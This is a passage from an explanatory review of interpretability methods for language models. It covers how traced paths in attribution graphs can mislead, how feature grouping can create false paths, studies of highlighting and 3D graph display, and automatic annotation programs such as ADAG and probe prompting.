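Even a path that passes its tests may not be the only good explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical tasks, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that the same circuit could have more than one interpretation. So reproducing the behaviour isn't enough to single out one explanation, though this doesn't prove that large language models have equally many.

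How researchers build an attribution graph also affects which path they find, as with the two graphs of the Copenhagen prompt in the previous section.

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to estimate which subgraph of a given size best reproduces a model's full output. Across a variety of models, a small subgraph made up mostly of nodes in early layers could reproduce the head of the output distribution, meaning the tokens the model rates most likely. But such a subgraph can contain many paths, and finding one subgraph that works doesn't rule out others.

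When a mechanism is already partly understood, researchers can check a traced path against findings from other methods instead of judging it only by whether it sounds plausible. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applied circuit tracing to the greater-than task, a test of numerical reasoning that researchers had already partly reverse-engineered. Its best cross-layer transcoder reached 59 percent token accuracy.

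### Why tell one path at all?

Describing a single path encourages overconfidence because the description sounds complete. "The model works out that Dallas is in Texas and recalls that the capital of Texas is Austin" is a satisfying explanation, and it isn't obvious that the shortcut is missing. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes, although checking them can take much longer than tracing them. A reader who stops after ten minutes has a hypothesis and may not know how much influence runs through other paths.

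The simplified diagrams don't solve this problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that respond to a prompt being about maths. This is reasonable for a diagram meant to show how the model picks one number over another. But people who see only the diagram can't tell whether a part is missing because it was uninteresting or because it wasn't explained.

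A claim about a single path can still be useful, even though it is partial, and nobody could use an explanation that listed every path. The claim "Texas features help the model choose Austin" allows for other influences. Experiments can test it, and the swap with California supported it. Ameisen and colleagues use their graphs mainly to generate partial claims like this one. They also argue that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if the model could have reached its answer without it, because several mechanisms often work together.

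Grouping similar features also makes a path more representative of the total influence than a path through single features. Suppose the strongest feature carries 50 percent of the influence at each of four hops, and two similar features carry another 20 percent each. The path through the strongest features carries 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. If all three features at each hop form a supernode, and every feature in one group gets 90 percent of its input from the next group, the grouped path carries 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. It merges 3⁴ = 81 small routes with roughly the same meaning.

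Models appear to spread one concept over several features, at least as transcoders describe them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. A path through one "say during" feature would therefore be too narrow an explanation, and a group of such features would be closer to what a reader means by the label. Important features can also be concentrated at a few token positions. For 1,000 facts, Liu and colleagues found more than three quarters of their selected nodes at either the last token of the subject's name or the last token of the prompt.

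A writer can make almost any path look dominant by widening the groups of features along it. If a "Texas" group also included features for Dallas, Houston and the American South, its share of the effect would rise, but its meaning would become vaguer. Lindsey and colleagues guarded against one form of this by choosing their labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

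### What to report beside a path

Anyone who describes one path should give its share of the total influence and say whether the path runs through single features or groups of features. The total should include error nodes and anything that pruning removed. If a path carries 35 percent of the influence in a pruned graph that retains 80 percent of the original total, the path carries 28 percent of the original (0.35 × 0.8).

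The next strongest paths should appear beside the one described, with their signs. A path that carries 35 percent of the effect is the main explanation if the next carries 5 percent, but only one of two if the next carries 33 percent. If the second path opposes the first, leaving it out would make the model's computation look more one-sided than it was. Node scores can't replace this list, because two nodes on the same path share the same influence and adding their scores counts it twice.

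Third, the narrator should report the result of any intervention and how strong the intervention was. In the acronym example from the previous section, Ameisen and colleagues found that reversing the "say _A" feature, which promotes an A in the second position, had little effect on the answer, but pushing it five times as hard did have an effect. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Both are legitimate ways to test whether a feature can influence an answer, but a reader told only that "inhibiting the feature changed the answer" would probably overestimate the feature's normal role. If nobody has run an intervention, the narrator should call the path a hypothesis.

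For the Dallas prompt, using the invented shares from the table, such a report could be short: "Routes from 'Dallas' through 'Texas' carry 35 percent of the influence on 'Austin', routes from 'capital' 38 percent, routes from 'state' 15 percent, and a route from 'Dallas' that bypasses 'Texas' 12 percent. All of them promote 'Austin'. When researchers inhibited the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered 'Sacramento'."

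## Highlighting, grouping and automatic description of paths

Designers can do part of a reader's work in advance. Highlighting a path saves the reader from searching for it, and adding depth makes its lines easier to tell apart. Grouping features leaves fewer nodes to visit, and automatic labels save the reader from working out what each node represents. But if the designer or a program makes a mistake, the reader may have no way of noticing it.

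### Highlighting the right path and the wrong one

In *Ephemeral Paths* (2011), Dawson, McGrenere and colleagues tested three kinds of highlighting. Thirty-two people looked at graphs of 300 nodes and 600 edges and reported how many hops separated a black start node from the nearest blue node. The answer was always between two and five. Each graph had three blue nodes and three green decoys.

Static highlighting marked part of the graph the whole time with circles around nodes and thicker, darker edges. Fading showed the highlighted part first, then faded in the rest of the graph over 10 seconds, after which that part was no longer marked. A third condition combined static highlighting with fading, and a fourth had no highlighting.

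The highlighted part was everything within three hops of the start node for half of the participants, and the shortest paths to all the blue nodes or all the green ones for the rest. It contained the answer in only half of the trials.

| Highlighted part | Time, compared with no highlighting | Errors, compared with no highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Three hops, answer inside | Shorter with all three kinds, least so with static | Fewer with all three kinds |
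| Three hops, answer outside | Shorter with all three kinds | Fewer with static and combined |
| Paths to the blue nodes | Shorter with all three kinds, most so with fading alone | Fewer with all three kinds |
| Paths to the green nodes | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The last row surprised the researchers, who had expected lasting highlights on the wrong paths to slow people down. One possible explanation is that the mistake was easy to see. Participants knew that the highlighted paths led to either blue or green nodes, so they knew to look elsewhere when a path ended at a green node. An attribution graph has no such sign that a highlighted path is minor, so the result doesn't show that misleading highlights are harmless there. The comparison also included only 16 people, so it could have missed a small effect.

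Fading alone was sometimes fastest, but it tended to produce more errors than the combination (p = 0.06 for the shortest-path groups). Twenty of the 32 participants liked the combination best, and 27 ranked the condition without highlighting last.

Highlighting a path by changing the colour and width of its edges can be a problem in attribution graphs, which may need colour to show an effect's sign and width to show its strength. *enRoute*, a program for exploring biological pathways, instead draws a contour around the chosen path. Its designers consider the contour easier to notice than recoloured edges.

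### Listing paths instead of tracing them

A program can also find and list the paths itself. In *Pathfinder* (Partl, Gratzl and colleagues, 2016), the user names a start node and an end node, and the program shows each path between them as a row of nodes. It ranks the rows by number of hops unless the user chooses or writes another score. A node that lies on several paths appears in several rows, so the program also draws a node-link diagram of the listed paths to show where they meet.

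A chemical biologist who co-wrote the paper tried the program on a network of about 11,000 genes and other molecules with 71,000 edges. She asked for paths from KRAS to MAPK3, two genes at opposite ends of a signalling chain involved in cancer, and the program returned 149. She ranked them by the average number of known biological pathways that neighbouring genes on the path shared. The established chain, KRAS–RAF1–MAP2K1–MAPK3, came first.

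The list saved work, since comparing 149 paths by tracing them would have been impractical. But this was one case in which the analyst already knew the right answer, and the score may not rank the right path first when that path is unfamiliar.

A ranked list would suit attribution graphs, where readers want the strongest path. The table of seven routes to "Austin" in the previous section is a small example. However, Pathfinder collects the shortest paths before it applies any other score. Once it has a set number of paths, it collects any others as long as the longest one found so far and then stops, so it can miss a strong path with more hops.

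Suppose three layers of ten nodes lie between a token and the output, and every node has an edge to every node in all later layers. This gives one direct path, 30 two-hop paths, 300 three-hop paths and 1,000 four-hop paths. With a limit of 100, the program would list all 331 paths of up to three hops and none of the four-hop paths, even if one of those were the strongest.

Searching by strength from the start would avoid this. Logarithms turn the product of a path's shares into a sum, so if each edge has a length of −ln(share), the path with the smallest total length is the strongest:

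- A direct edge with a share of 0.1 has a length of 2.30.
- A two-hop path with shares of 0.5 and 0.6 has a length of 0.69 + 0.51 = 1.20.

The stronger path, with two hops, is also the "shorter" one on this measure. Because no share is greater than 1, no length is negative, so standard algorithms for weighted shortest paths will work.

### Separating lines in depth

Two lines that cross on a flat page can pass at different depths in a three-dimensional drawing. A viewer can then tell them apart by using both eyes or turning the drawing.

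*Path Tracing in 2D, 3D, and Physicalized Networks* (McGuffin, Servera and Forest, 2022) describes an experiment that Ware and Mitchell published in 2008. Participants had five seconds to decide whether the shortest path between two nodes had two hops or three. They made the fewest errors with a slowly rotating, stereoscopic 3D drawing, and more with a flat one.

The flat drawings in that experiment had straight edges, and participants could not interact with them. So McGuffin and colleagues tested whether better flat drawings would close the gap. Thirty-four people wore a virtual reality headset and looked for shortest paths of one to five hops in networks of 70 nodes and 140 edges. They could turn the network or bring it closer with one hand. In the flat drawings, a layout program bent the edges to make better use of space and reduce ambiguity. In half of the conditions, people could also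 point at a node with a mouse to highlight its edges.

People still made fewer errors with the three-dimensional drawings on paths of two to four hops (p < 0.0000005). The researchers had registered this prediction before the experiment, which makes the result more convincing. The evidence that the mouse reduced errors was weak (p < 0.09). In flat drawings, the mouse seemed to help with paths of two and three hops but not four.

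McGuffin and colleagues suggest that the mouse sometimes led people to follow longer paths than necessary. Highlighting a node's edges shows where the reader could go next, but the reader still has to choose a branch. In the 2011 experiment, by contrast, the program had already found the paths it highlighted.

Depth may have helped partly by making the paths straighter, and so easier to see as continuous, as well as by separating the lines. The shortest paths were on average 1.40 times as long as the straight line between their ends in three dimensions, compared with 1.51 times in the flat drawings. The experiment may also exaggerate the benefit of depth, because the researchers made the flat layouts by flattening the three-dimensional ones. A program that arranged the nodes for a flat page from the start might have produced clearer drawings.

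In a second experiment, 12 people used both virtual networks and 3D-printed ones that they could touch. The researchers found no difference in errors between the two. With the printed networks, people often kept their fingertips on the end nodes while they searched, and nine of the 12 touched nodes along the path. This presumably saved them from remembering those positions. McGuffin and colleagues propose virtual marks that stay on a node as a fingertip does, and similar marks could work on a flat screen.

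Depth may help less with attribution graphs, because features need labels of several words, whereas the nodes in these experiments had two-character labels. McGuffin and colleagues list hard-to-read text and objects that hide one another among the known problems of three-dimensional displays.

### How grouping can create a false path

Grouping features into supernodes by hand is slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites an estimate that fully annotating one graph takes a researcher one to two hours. At that rate, a thousand graphs would take a full-time researcher at least six months.

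Grouping features hides differences between them, just as treating several variables as one does. Suppose a graph's only edges run from feature a to b1 to e, and from feature d to b2 to c. If b1 and b2 both seem to represent Texas, an annotator may merge them into a supernode, B.

| | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | a → b1 → e and d → b2 → c | a → B → e, a → B → c, d → B → e and d → B → c |
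| Share of c's input that comes from a | 0% | 50% |
| Share of c's input that comes from d | 100% | 50% |

The merged diagram contains a path from a to c that doesn't exist in the original graph. The shares are calculated as if a and d contribute equally to B, so this false path seems to carry half of the influence on c. It resembles the false connections in edge bundles, but enlarging the drawing won't help, because the separate features are no longer in it.

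Testing each edge separately won't reveal the mistake either. Suppressing a makes part of B less active, which seems to confirm the edge from a to B, and suppressing B makes c less active, which seems to confirm the edge from B to c. To find the error, researchers would have to suppress a and check whether c changes, or calculate a's total influence on c before grouping, which would be zero.

Merging features is safe if they have the same inputs and outputs, which is also the condition for sharing strands in a confluent drawing. Features in a language model will rarely meet this condition exactly, so an annotator has to decide how much difference to accept.

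Grouping can also create a loop that the original graph doesn't have. In the Copenhagen graph described earlier, Copenhagen features and Denmark features repeatedly strengthened each other through the layers. If an annotator turns each set into a supernode, each supernode will have an edge to the other, and a reader can no longer tell which step came first.

### Three programs that group features

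Researchers have automated grouping in several ways, which differ in the information the program uses. Patel and colleagues use only written descriptions. Their annotator is GPT-5 mini, a language model made by OpenAI. It works as follows:

1. Describe each feature from five texts that strongly activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses.
2. Read the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, then name groups and assign features to them.
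3. Assign the remaining features in batches of 50, or leave them out.
4. Merge groups that mean the same thing, drop irrelevant ones and move misplaced features.

This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores each feature's layer and token position and how influence flows between features. It could therefore merge b1 and b2 if their descriptions match.

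*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) names and groups features by how they respond to new prompts. A language model writes four or five short probes about concepts in the original prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program measures each feature on every probe, and fixed rules assign it a role and a name. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph was active on "is", which made it look like a detector for that word. In the probes it was also active on "the" and "as", usually just before "capital", so the rules named it "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and name then form a supernode.

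In the Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, this method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The grouped features carried 53 percent of the influence from the prompt to the output, compared with 30 percent in a hand-annotated graph. But only 21 features were grouped in that graph, so the automatic grouping was almost certain to account for more of the influence. The rules also don't check which features feed into which, so they can create false paths too.

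ADAG, the program by Arora and colleagues, comes closest to checking this. It works directly with the units of the model's MLPs. For each unit, it estimates how much each prompt token contributed to its activity and how much the unit contributed to each likely output. It then combines the similarity of two units' inputs (I) with the similarity of their outputs (O), treating negative similarities as zero:

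combined similarity = 2 × I × O ÷ (I + O)

If two units have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, their plain average would be 0.5, but this formula gives 0.18. Units score highly only if both their inputs and their outputs are similar. In the example above, if a and d came from different tokens, b1 and b2 would have little input similarity, and the program would tend to keep them apart.

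The formula also helps to keep units with opposing effects out of the same group, where those effects could cancel out. With 64 groups, Arora and colleagues found almost no pairs of units in the same group whose output effects were all opposite. Simpler clustering methods produced such pairs in 10 to 23 percent of cases.

Some false paths could remain because the program compares the effects of prompt tokens and the effects on outputs, but not the features in between. Two units could depend on the same tokens and promote the same answer while belonging to different chains.

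### Do the labels fit?

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with those in 15 hand-annotated graphs. They also gave a language model a description of a group and asked it to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to that group. In another test, the model had to identify which five of ten texts activated a feature in the group.

| Groups made by | Correct feature | Correct texts |
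|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| The program, from the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| The program, from all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random choice | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The program's advantage in the first test is unsurprising, because it had formed its groups by reading feature descriptions like those in the test. People may have grouped features for other reasons, such as position in the graph. In the text test, which relied less directly on the descriptions, the program and the people did about equally well.

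ADAG tests its descriptions of groups by having a language model predict each group's measured effects from its description. Arora and colleagues compared a human expert's descriptions with automatic ones on eight groups that people had chosen for the Dallas circuit. For the groups' inputs, the average correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.78 with the expert's descriptions and 0.77 with the automatic ones. For their outputs, it was 0.65 and 0.81. However, the program kept the best of 20 automatic descriptions for each group according to this same score, which gave the automatic descriptions an advantage.

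These tests measure whether a label helps a language model predict what activates a group or what the group promotes. A label can score well and still mislead people about the group's role. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful advice about taking pills. Switching off a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" reduced harmful answers from 28 percent to zero. The researchers suspect that the group supports following instructions in general, but a reader might conclude from the label that the model had stopped processing information about medication.

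Labels can also be too broad to explain a calculation. Patel and colleagues found that their program's labels for arithmetic prompts missed structure that earlier research had identified.

### Do the groups affect the answer?

Another kind of test changes the groups' activity and checks the model's answer. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 two-step questions like the Dallas one, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country. Their program produced a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of the questions. In two of the other three, the features for that step were present but the program had not grouped them, and in the third, no such features remained in the pruned graph. Suppressing the recovered supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activity raised it.

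The figure of 97 shows that the program reliably finds and names a step researchers already expect, but it doesn't measure how often the edges into and out of that node are right. Because the questions all had the same simple structure, the figure is also weak evidence of how well the program handles prompts whose intermediate steps are unknown.

Birardi and Paulo tested their groups by swapping one item for another. To change an answer from Indiana's capital to Minnesota's, for example, they suppressed groups for Indiana and amplified groups for Minnesota. As controls, they amplified and suppressed either random features or the most influential features in the graph, regardless of label.

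| Question | Swaps tried | Success with labelled groups | With random features | With the most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book containing a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

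The controls show that the labels identify features with the intended effect, at least for capitals and books. In 49 swaps towards Austin, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the hand-made ones 38 times, too small a difference to say which are better. Both versions used automatic groups for the state being replaced, because only the Dallas graph had hand-made ones.

A successful swap doesn't confirm a path, because amplifying features that promote "Austin" can produce "Austin" even if the diagram is wrong about what normally activates them. Birardi and Paulo also tried different combinations of groups for the city, the state and the answer, and counted a swap as successful if any combination worked.

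Arora and colleagues' results for the Dallas prompt leave a similar gap. Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent, so the group affects the answer. However, the label covers both the city and the state, so the hop from "Dallas" to "Texas", which a reader would most want to check, may lie inside the group. The published diagram also shows only the 50 strongest edges between groups, so an edge missing from it could exist but be too weak to appear.

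### What people understand from the diagrams

None of these tests measured how well people understand the finished diagrams. Researchers could test this directly by giving readers the same attribution graph with hand-made groups, automatic groups or no groups, and asking them to predict how the model's answer would change if a particular feature were suppressed. A reader misled by a false path from a to c would predict that suppressing a changes c. The researchers could then check the prediction on the model instead of judging how convincing the reader's explanation sounds.

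Patel and colleagues used their diagrams to look for something new. Their program annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia. At their quoted prices, this would cost about 30 to 60 dollars. Another language model rated how interesting the graphs were, and the researchers examined ten of them by hand and found two worth presenting.

In one graph, Gemma completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The prompt doesn't mention water, but the graph contained several groups related to rivers, and the model went on to write "of the Flathead River". The researchers think the model may have planned the river's name in advance. The automatic labels made this easy to spot, but confirming it would require intervening on the river groups. Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs by hand, so it is unclear how many interesting cases the ratings missed.
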